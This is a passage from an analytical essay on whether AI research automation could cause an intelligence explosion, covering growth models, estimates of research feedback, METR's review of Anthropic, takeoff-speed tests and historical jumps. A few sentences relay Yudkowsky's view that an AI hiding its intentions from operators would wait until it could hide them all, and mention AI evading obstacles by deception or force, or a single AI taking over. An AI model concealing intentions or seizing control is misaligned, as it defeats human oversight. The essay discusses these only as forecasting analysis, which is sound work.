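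Sotala expected designed AI to be much easier to modify, because its makers could build it to be understandable and it could read its own design documents. Today's trained systems fit this description only partly, because people write the training program, but training sets billions of weights that nobody can read like ordinary code. Developers can still change the program, train a small version and measure the result, so a trained system is easier to alter and test than an emulation, even where nobody understands it much better. Such changes also require no new chips, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software improvements made by AI could plausibly keep accelerating with hardware held constant.

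Editable algorithms would let a mind add specialised parts. People see a blue object as blue in yellow or red light because their visual system corrects for the lighting. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's proposal for a "codic cortex" that would similarly recognise the same procedure in two differently written programs. A part that specialised in designing other parts would be especially valuable. But language models have learned to program well without a module designed for code, so general training may achieve much of what Sotala hoped for from specialised parts.

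Higher-bandwidth communication would help groups of minds. People often misunderstand each other because they attach different meanings to the same words. Digital minds could instead exchange their internal representations directly. This should work best between copies, whose representations match, although copies also have the least new information to share. Systems trained separately would need a way to translate, because the same pattern of numbers can mean different things in each.

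A mind with direct access to its own states could record how it reached a conclusion and revise the step that went wrong. Muehlhauser and Salamon observe that people can inspect and change their thinking only in a few fixed ways. An emulation could also avoid fatigue if its operators saved it while it was rested and restored that version whenever it tired, though it would lose whatever it had learned since. But a mind able to edit its motives might make itself feel successful without achieving anything. Access also doesn't guarantee understanding, since developers can already record every number inside a language model and still struggle to explain most of what it does.

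How far these changes could go depends partly on what intelligence is. Sotala contrasts intelligence that follows from a compact theory, like relativity, with intelligence that is a collection of separate tricks, like a Swiss army knife. One insight into a compact theory could improve everything a mind does, whereas separate tricks would need improving one by one.

### Whether human reasoning is near a plateau

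A much better design for minds may not exist. Scientific American reports that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains but use the same basic arrangement of circuits for vision, smell, navigation and the memory of events. Because evolution reached this arrangement repeatedly, it may be hard to improve on. But it would then be only the best arrangement of neurons that evolution could reach by small steps, and software doesn't need neurons.

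The objection is harder to answer when it concerns tasks instead of brains. No amount of intelligence can beat perfect play at noughts and crosses, and a cleverer forecaster cannot make up for missing measurements. Parts of science could be similar. Yudkowsky sketches a sceptic's future in which engineers build a machine as clever as von Neumann, but it achieves less than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made. In this future, millions of such machines achieve only slightly more than one does.

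One sceptical argument is that an AI's gains from working on itself would quickly level off. Suppose that w units of work produce a gain of log(w). With 1,000 units, the gain is 6.908. If the AI adds that gain to its work, the next gain is log(1,006.908), or 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers a milder case, in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Going from 100 units of intelligence to 1,000 then makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, so each doubling takes longer than the last and there is no explosion. The post compares designing machines to playing chess, but acknowledges that nobody can be sure the comparison holds.

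Muehlhauser and Salamon reply that humans are probably just the first species on Earth able to build a technological civilisation, and that the first is unlikely to be the best possible design. The timing complicates this a little, since brains stopped growing long before farming. But they probably stopped because larger brains needed more food, made birth harder and didn't lead to more surviving children, and none of these reasons shows that more intelligence would have been useless. Yudkowsky also points to obvious weaknesses in human thinking. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and they play chess with a visual system that evolved for spotting predators.

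These replies make a ceiling at exactly the human level unlikely, but they don't show how much a better mind would gain on any particular task or what it would cost to build. An apparent plateau can also be misleading, because a barely visible gain on short tasks can make much longer tasks possible.

Computing power has diminishing returns in chess, where each further gain in playing strength requires multiplying the computing power used. Machines still passed the human world champion in 1997 and kept improving, because engineers kept supplying faster computers and better programs. If designing minds is like chess, AI could go far beyond human ability without improving itself at an accelerating rate.

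## AI systems that speed up AI research

People wrote the chess programs that beat the world champion, and people went on improving them. In Good's argument, machines take over that work. Writers disagree about whether a similar shift has happened before.

Yudkowsky thinks past transitions in replication and intelligence do not predict an intelligence explosion from digital minds, because they lacked a feedback loop that AI could have. In his account, natural selection produced brains, but brains never redesigned natural selection. Humans then invented writing, science and computers, but never redesigned their own brains. A modern physicist knows far more than an early farmer but has much the same brain. An AI that redesigns AI would improve its own ability to make further improvements.

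Hanson answers that innovations have long made further innovation easier. Printing, universities and computers all did this. If he is right, past growth already reflects this self-improvement, and AI would strengthen a feedback loop that has run for centuries without causing an intelligence explosion.

Each of them must allow some exceptions. Sexual reproduction lets natural selection combine useful mutations from two parents, so evolution improved its own search at least once. The loops Hanson has in mind all passed through human researchers, whose brains stayed the same and whose numbers grew slowly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that if "recursive self-improvement" covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, it could apply to almost every technology in history.

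A self-improvement loop can also achieve very little. A compiler is a program that turns source code into machine instructions, and a good one can compile its own source code into a faster version of itself. But the faster compiler produces the same instructions as the old one, so compiling it again gains nothing. It is therefore more useful to ask how much further improvement each improvement produces than whether a loop exists.

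### The standard model

Most recent attempts to answer it start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the efficiency of AI algorithms. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much work of the same quality.
- dA/dt is how fast A rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant that sets how productive each researcher is.
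- λ, which is at most 1, again says how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time.
- β says how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 0, a fixed group of researchers improves A by the same percentage every year. At 1, they add the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows whenever β is above 0. AI researchers change this because better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. If C is the computing power available for running AI researchers, then L = CA, and the equation becomes

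dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the familiar growth equation with exponent r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

Each doubling of A has two effects on the percentage growth rate. It doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the rate by 2^λ, and it uses up the easier ideas, which divides the rate by 2^β. Here is one case on each side of the line, with a first doubling of six months in both:

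| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of twice as many researchers | × 1.52 | × 1.32 |
| Effect of harder ideas | × 0.76 | × 0.66 |
| Change in growth rate when A doubles | × 1.15 | × 0.87 |
| Growth exponent (r) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 21 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 2.9 years | 10.1 years |

The right-hand column is not an explosion, but it still brings a thousandfold gain in efficiency in about ten years.

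Roodman estimates that ideas in the American economy get harder to find with φ = −3, which corresponds to β = 4 in this notation. Since λ cannot exceed 1, a loop with that β could never accelerate by itself. The argument for an explosion therefore depends on AI algorithms being much easier to improve than technology in general.

The model also leaves out gains in intelligence. Ord notes that it describes a "labour explosion", in which the same chips run more and more researchers of unchanged ability. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

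### Growth faster than exponential that never reaches infinity

In the standard equation, any exponent above 1 makes A infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of equation. If dA/dt = A log(A), the growth rate keeps rising forever, but A remains finite at every date. This could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose with the logarithm of the number of colleagues. However, few equations combine an ever-rising growth rate with a finite A, and replacing A log(A) with even A^1.001 would make A infinite at a finite date.

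Developers have to finish and train a new AI system before it can work on its successor. The time this full round takes is called the generation time. The standard equation leaves out this delay and assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately. Including the delay changes the model's results. Ord compares the process to the howl of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps.

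If improvement comes in steps, A is still finite after n rounds, because each round adds a finite amount. In Roodman's example of an accelerating economy, the stocks go 1, 2, 6, 42, because each generation adds the square of the previous stock. The next values are 1,806 and about 3.3 million, which are still finite, whereas the same rule written as a continuous equation has an exponent of 2 and soon reaches infinity.

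To reach infinity by a finite date, AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds by then. Ord proves that this happens only under two conditions:

1. The generation times shrink quickly enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
2. A keeps growing without any upper limit.

Meeting one condition, even by a wide margin, does not make up for failing the other. If round n takes 1/n years, the rounds get ever shorter, but their total length has no limit, so A never becomes infinite even if every round multiplies it by 2^A. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, all the rounds together take about a century, and A reaches infinity by then even if round n adds only 1/n to it.

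Shrinking doubling times do not show that A will become infinite in a finite time. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, for example, would not show it. If each round takes a year but brings a bigger gain than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero while A stays finite.

A limit of three months on a round of improvement shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that each round doubles A, that the first takes a year, and that each later round takes half as long as the one before until it reaches the limit:

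| Months since the start | A with no limit | A with a three-month limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 4 |
| 21 | 8 | 8 |
| 24 | infinite | 16 |
| 36 | | 256 |
| 48 | | 4,096 |

The limit keeps A from reaching infinity but rules out little else. A doubles in the first year and grows 16-fold a year from the third year on. If later rounds also brought larger gains than earlier ones, growth would keep accelerating despite the limit.

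Ord thinks a limit of this kind is likely. An AI system can quickly rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions, but such changes affect only a small part of what makes it a good researcher and would soon run out. Better training methods take months to produce results, and a new way of printing chips can take decades. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a similar delay in its model, and adds that only part of each gain in ability may survive the development process and speed up research.

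Ord therefore expects an explosion, if one occurs, to go through phases:

1. Human researchers produce steady exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the research, rounds get shorter, and the growth rate climbs.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again at a much faster pace.
4. Improvements run out, and capability levels off.

From the outside, the first three phases would look like one of Hanson's changes of growth mode, in which growth accelerates from one steady rate to another. Yudkowsky's mechanism could therefore produce Hanson's pattern. The new rate would depend on the shortest possible generation time and the gain per round, which are unrelated to how large the jumps to farming and industry were.

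### Estimates of the exponent

Nobody has yet seen AI run this loop without people, so estimates of λ and β come from research by people. When efficiency improves at a steady rate, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. The growth exponent is above 1 exactly when the ratio is above 1.

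Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort at AI companies has roughly tripled every year, since staff numbers have grown two- to threefold a year and computing power about threefold. They list several published estimates of how fast efficiency has risen. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives:

| What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year | λ/β | Exponent if λ = 0.5 |
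|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Basic training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Basic training, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.06 |
| All of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.26 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure, which is exactly at the threshold between slowing down and speeding up. The true value could easily be on either side.

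Other estimates slightly favour acceleration. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in 2025, concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated λ/β at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With λ at 0.5, the exponent is 1.08, with a range from 0.25 to 1.36. They thought it about 60% likely that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten. The two papers are not independent evidence, because both draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

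Revenue creates further feedback loops, because better AI earns more money to spend on chips and data, which make AI better still. Davidson and other colleagues worked out in 2026 how to combine such loops, and Cunningham and colleagues present a simplified version that adds their strengths together. If the research loop had a strength of 0.6 and the revenue loops had strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, no single loop could sustain acceleration, but together they could, with a total strength of 1.1. Acceleration that relied on the revenue loops would be slower, because chips and data centres take time to build.

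### Computing power for experiments

The standard model treats labour as the only input to research, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a thousand times as many researchers would have to share the same chips. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for the final training runs of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not go directly into a product.

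How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often write

R = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

R is research effort, L is labour, E is computing power for experiments, and a is the weight of labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, says how easily one input can stand in for the other. By one 2024 estimate, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing large models, so suppose that a is one third. If AI then multiplied labour by 1,000 while the chips stayed the same, the results would be:

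| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Rise in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (labour is a poor substitute) | 1.5-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 2 (labour is a good substitute) | 126-fold |

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips. Their results were inconclusive, in large part because it is unclear how well small experiments can substitute for ones near the size of the best models.

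New algorithms may also need more computing power before they are useful. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most past improvements helped large models much more than small ones, so the table of estimates has different figures for each. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case, in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithmic quality. With both at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising algorithmic quality to a million leaves capability at 10,000 unless computing power also increases. They also suggest a less discouraging explanation for why past improvements favored large models. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more computing power each year, and they might have found other methods if they had not.

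Eth and Davidson consider two obstacles, the computing power that experiments require and the months it takes to train a new system from scratch, and find possible ways around both. According to Forethought's summary of their argument, better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If that continues, the same chips could run more experiments each year and finish each training run sooner.

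When training becomes twice as efficient, developers can either train an equally good model in half the time or use the full time to train a better one. Competition has usually pushed them towards better models. As long as it does, the time between model generations stays roughly constant, and growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains per generation.

### Thorstad's objections

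Thorstad doubts that AI progress would keep accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is right that such a strong claim needs strong evidence. Estimates of the exponent fall on both sides of the threshold for accelerating progress, and the feedback loop between population and ideas, the best historical example of one that accelerated growth, later broke down.

He also argues that good ideas get harder to find. His example is Moore's law, which took about 18 times as many researchers to sustain in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over that period while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. That makes λ/β roughly 5, far above the threshold for accelerating progress. If every doubling of chip performance had also doubled the number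 of researchers, as it might with digital minds, progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find. The growing difficulty of research counts against an explosion only if it outpaces the growth that is possible in research effort.

Bottlenecks are a better objection. Suppose that two parts of training each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part came to need no computing power, the total would fall by half and then stop falling. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts than others. Improvements to a single part can also run out. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double in speed. The usual reply is that AI would then turn to the next bottleneck. A digital mind with every human research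 skill could presumably do so, but today's systems are best where a program can check their answers, and the remaining bottlenecks may involve the work that is hardest to check.

Physical limits on energy and transistor size mean that growth must end eventually, but not necessarily soon. Algorithms can also improve without new chips. Ord nevertheless warns against assuming that an explosion would continue until it reached the limits of physics or intelligence. It might stall much earlier, for example for lack of data to train certain skills.

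Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence rises more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. Ord's discussion of chess shows that the same progress can support Thorstad or his opponents, depending on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Three such gains look linear as ratings (400, 800, 1,200) but exponential as odds (10, 100, 1,000).

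The scale that matters for a research loop is how much each gain in AI ability adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues note that the strength of the whole loop is the same whichever scale one uses to measure ability, the intermediate step. So whether benchmark scores rise linearly or exponentially doesn't settle whether an explosion will happen.

Without further evidence, the objections together make acceleration over many orders of magnitude unlikely. They are weaker against a short burst of acceleration. Seven doublings would be a 128-fold gain, which could matter a great deal even if growth then slowed.

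### What AI companies report about themselves

Most measurements of AI's contribution to AI research come from the companies that sell it. Anthropic put the share of its research that Claude "leads" at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. It found that its Claude Mythos Preview model made better choices than human researchers about what to do next 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

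These figures show that AI is doing much more of the work, but not how much faster AI is improving. Twice as much code can be less than twice as valuable, and a company can spend a hundred times more on AI coding because it is useful or because it is cheap.

People's impressions of how much AI speeds them up are weak evidence. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, and AI probably now saves programmers time, but they may still misjudge how much.

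### Tests of AI systems as researchers

AI systems look less capable in outside tests of whole research projects than in the companies' figures. In a study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, more than 100 language researchers wrote research ideas or judged ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had produced them. The AI-generated ideas compared well with the human ones, but AI systems had more trouble carrying ideas out. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra described four attempts in 2026 to have AI systems produce a research paper without help. Three failed, and the systems showed poor judgment about what to test and made errors in testing it.

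The companies' own safety reports show a similar split. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but often fail at complicated debugging. Optimisation suits them because they can measure whether each attempt helped.

Cunningham and colleagues use this difference to separate narrow from broad progress. AI could become very good at making algorithms more efficient, and the loop could accelerate, while AI improved at less measurable work only at the ordinary rate. Most of the economy would then change little despite the explosion in efficiency, at least until the narrow systems discovered something that helped with everything else.

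### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop is now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

1. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency raises the score by about 6.5 points.
2. On their central estimate, efficiency rises in proportion to research effort.
3. So the loop sustains itself if 6.5 more points raise research effort about 2.7-fold, which takes an increase of roughly 15% per point.

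Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If that were true, research productivity would have risen by 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been increasing, so the loop could cross the threshold later.

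The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Differences in how much people trust self-reported productivity gains could explain much of the gap between these estimates. If AI had made researchers only 1.4 times as productive, the low end of the range that technical workers reported to METR, the gain would be about 2% per point, and the loop would need to be seven times stronger.

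Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* presents further arguments on both sides. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each further gain has required more resources, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where systems went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous open problems within a few years. He estimates that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work each week. His estimate may well be right about labour, but it does not address how many of those researchers' experiments the available chips could run.

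### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best outside evidence so far appeared on 5 November 2026, after METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

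Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks is nearly double its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers, which would mean that AI alone has raised the pace about 1.7-fold.

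METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's own estimates from the autumn because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic's estimates fell short of a clear doubling. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the later one for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7 times. METR's figure is also higher than the 1.15 to 1.3 times that Greenblatt had expected for the year.

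METR gives several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate overall progress. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the analysis on trust. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

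In informal polls, staff estimated that Anthropic's newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company as much. The staff estimate is compatible with a much smaller company-wide speedup, because if λ is 0.3, the value that Greenblatt and Lifland assumed for their imaginary companies, twelve times as much labour would raise the pace of progress about 2.1-fold. But if λ is that low, the loop could accelerate without more chips only if research slowed very little as ideas got harder to find (β below 0.3).

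A doubled pace is consistent with both the early stage of an intelligence explosion and a one-time gain from a very good new tool. Computing power and staff grew throughout the year, so METR's result cannot show whether the acceleration would have continued without that growth. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

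Ord proposes that leading AI companies report their generation times, which would help tell these possibilities apart. The Indian Express reports that three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. The gaps of a month or two cannot be treated as generation times, because the models' training may have overlapped and no public information shows how much each contributed to the next. If each model did much of the work on its successor, a three-month minimum would already be too long.

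## How abrupt and how concentrated a transition would be

How quickly growth changes and how many actors share the gain are separate questions. AI research could speed up sharply without anyone pulling ahead if every developer found the same improvement in the same month. Even a slow speedup could leave one developer far in front. If the leader's AI doubled in capability every 10 months and its rivals' every 12, the ratio between them would double every five years. A takeoff inside one project is usually called local, and one that spreads across the economy is called worldwide.

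### How long earlier changeovers took

Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that each change of growth mode took much less time than the economy had previously taken to double. The change to farming took a few millennia, and the change to industry took a few centuries. The economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, so in *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) expected the next change to take "a few years at most".

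With 3,000 years for farming and 300 for industry as round figures, the rule gives:

| Changeover | Previous doubling time | Changeover as a share of it | The same share of 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 224,000 years | 1.3% | 2.4 months |
| Industry | 909 years | 33% | 5 years |

The two shares differ about 25-fold, so the regularity is loose. If foragers doubled every 1,700 years, as the radiocarbon evidence suggests, the change to farming took more than one doubling time rather than 1% of one. On Hanson's preferred curve, the change to industry had only reached its midpoint by 2020, which would make it slower than the table shows.

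In his more gradual scenario, modelled on the industrial revolution, the economy starts doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. It might then grow a millionfold in two more years, doubling about every five weeks on average. A transition like the one to farming would be even faster.

### Christiano's test

Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore require growth of about 19% a year for four years, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown.

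If annual growth reaches 100% after four years of 15%, 20%, 25% and 40%, output had already more than doubled, to 2.4 times its starting level, and the takeoff was slow. If the four years were instead 5%, 8%, 15% and 40%, output had not quite doubled, reaching 1.83 times its starting level, and the takeoff was fast. Growth sped up every year in both cases.

Smooth acceleration passes the test easily. With a growth exponent of r, the doubling just before a one-year doubling takes 2^(r−1) years. That is about a year and a half at Roodman's estimate of 1.55 for the long-run economy, and four years when r is 3, so failing the test takes a much sharper break than Roodman's estimate implies. In Hanson's gradual scenario, the growth rate climbs by a steady percentage for three years, from doubling every 15 years to doubling every year. Output would then rise only about 64% in the four years before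 the first one-year doubling began, so a repeat of the industrial revolution on Hanson's timing would narrowly fail the test and count as fast.

Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, applied the same test to estimates of past world output. He looked for times when the economy doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled within four times as many, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginning of farming, apparently without an earlier doubling in as little as 24,000 years. The industrial revolution did not meet the test. So farming is the only precedent for a fast takeoff in this sense, and the evidence for it comes from the least reliable figures in the series.

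Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks a slightly worse version of any invention usually comes first and is nearly as useful. AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it, and would already speed up growth. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Yudkowsky's objection

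In a discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but doubts they will matter much. He argues that a design with 95% of the necessary ideas can have far less than 10% of the effect. The nuclear pile in Chicago was nearly critical an hour before it became critical, and the Wright brothers' prototypes were not planes that flew 80% slower than the Flyer. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

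Yudkowsky also thinks world output is a poor measure of what AI can do. He says researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add almost nothing to output. An AI that could hide most but not all of its intentions from its operators would have a reason to wait until it could hide them all. He mainly expects output to keep growing at around 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, with no four-year doubling beforehand.

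The regulatory part of this argument seems right, since slow approval can keep useful AI out of the output figures for years. But such delay produces a fast takeoff only if later AI can get around the same obstacles by persuasion, deception or force, which needs a separate argument.

Output can also jump when AI progress is steady. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of the economy and the rest grows by 3% a year. If the AI part triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI makes up about half of the economy, and output has already more than doubled over the previous four years. If the AI part grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI makes up only 11% of the economy. Output is then just 26% higher than four years earlier,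 so the takeoff counts as fast. In this second case, someone watching the AI part would have had two years of warning, but someone watching only total output would have had little.

### Sudden jumps in earlier technologies

Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions is a claim about technology in general, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) provides direct evidence on it. The investigation looked for inventions that seemed to have caused a sudden jump, chose a measure for each, such as the height of the tallest structure, and collected that measure's history. It expressed each jump as the number of years of ordinary progress that arrived early. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

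They called a jump "large" at 100 years or more. They called it "robust" if, in their judgment, the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it. Across 38 trends they found:

| | Jumps of at least 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years | Large and robust jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

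On average, large and robust jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend. These figures overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain them. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, counted 12 "big" jumps among 50 technologies and guessed that a third of those jumps would prove large and robust, or 4 in 50. It suggests that even this rate may be too high.

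*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind the large and robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the long-range Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile, and a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures.

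Several of these jumps came from a threshold. Aeroplanes got steadily faster from 1903, but none could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did in 1919, sixteen years of gradual improvement showed up in the record all at once, and the crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner's. Grace notes that someone who tracked the range and speed of rockets could have predicted the jump from missiles in the same way. AI may have similar thresholds. For example, an agent that gets stuck every few hours and needs a person's help cannot run a laboratory, however quickly it improves in other ways.

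A large jump on one measure can bring little or no improvement on another. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives but were not clearly more cost-effective. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. Rapid progress can also be followed by a long pause. The Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids within about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

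None of this was a transition, because a transition requires growth to stay faster. Some of AI Impacts' other findings are better precedents. After the discovery of the new superconductors, the record temperature rose about 14 times as fast as before. The doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 soon after the printing press appeared. The ratings of the best chess programs, however, never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. Most technologies fit Christiano's view, but sudden jumps are too common to rule one out for AI, even after allowing for how the researchers chose their cases.

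### Who gained from earlier transitions

| Transition | How widely the gain spread |
|---|---|
| First replicators | All known life descends from one ancestral population |
| Human intelligence | One human species remains |
| Farming | Several regions developed it separately, and it spread over millennia |
| Industry | It began in Britain and reached much of the world within two centuries |

The winners seem to have become less exclusive over time. But the top row is weaker evidence of a takeover than it looks, because over billions of years chance extinctions can leave a single surviving family even if it had no advantage, and a replicator can also win just by being common. The human case is clearer, since our ancestors spread into regions where other human species lived, and those species disappeared after some interbreeding.

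Hanson offers three explanations for the trend in *Outside View of Singularity*. One is that each doubling of the economy has come to contain fewer human generations, which leaves less time for a successful group to outbreed the rest. Suppose that a group has 1% more surviving children per generation than its neighbours, and that it keeps this advantage for one doubling time before they catch up. With 25-year generations:

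| Era | Generations per doubling | Growth relative to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 8,960 | Enough to replace everyone |
| Farming | 36 | 44% |
| Industry | 0.6 | 0.6% |

Another explanation is that ideas have become easier to share. A useful gene spreads mainly because its carriers outbreed everyone else, but a neighbour can copy a useful crop or a steam engine. Hanson's remaining explanation is that trade makes groups depend on one another, so it is harder for one to displace the rest, because a winner's suppliers and customers gain too. Britain started the industrial revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, whereas Western Europe gained a great deal relative to everyone else. Hanson therefore expects only moderate inequality from the next transition, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

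Hanson acknowledges that the argument about generations depends on how long a generation takes, and digital minds would reverse its conclusion. If a round of AI improvement took three months, 15 years would contain 60 rounds. A developer that gained 10% more than its rivals in each round would finish about 300 times ahead. In that case, his forecast depends on ideas continuing to leak and developers continuing to need one another.

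### Whether an AI project could keep its gains

In their published debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly agreed on what makes a contest unequal. Hanson listed factors such as unequal resources, early wins that make later ones easier, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Leaks, shared standards and trade counteract these factors. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added two factors that he thought would set AI apart.

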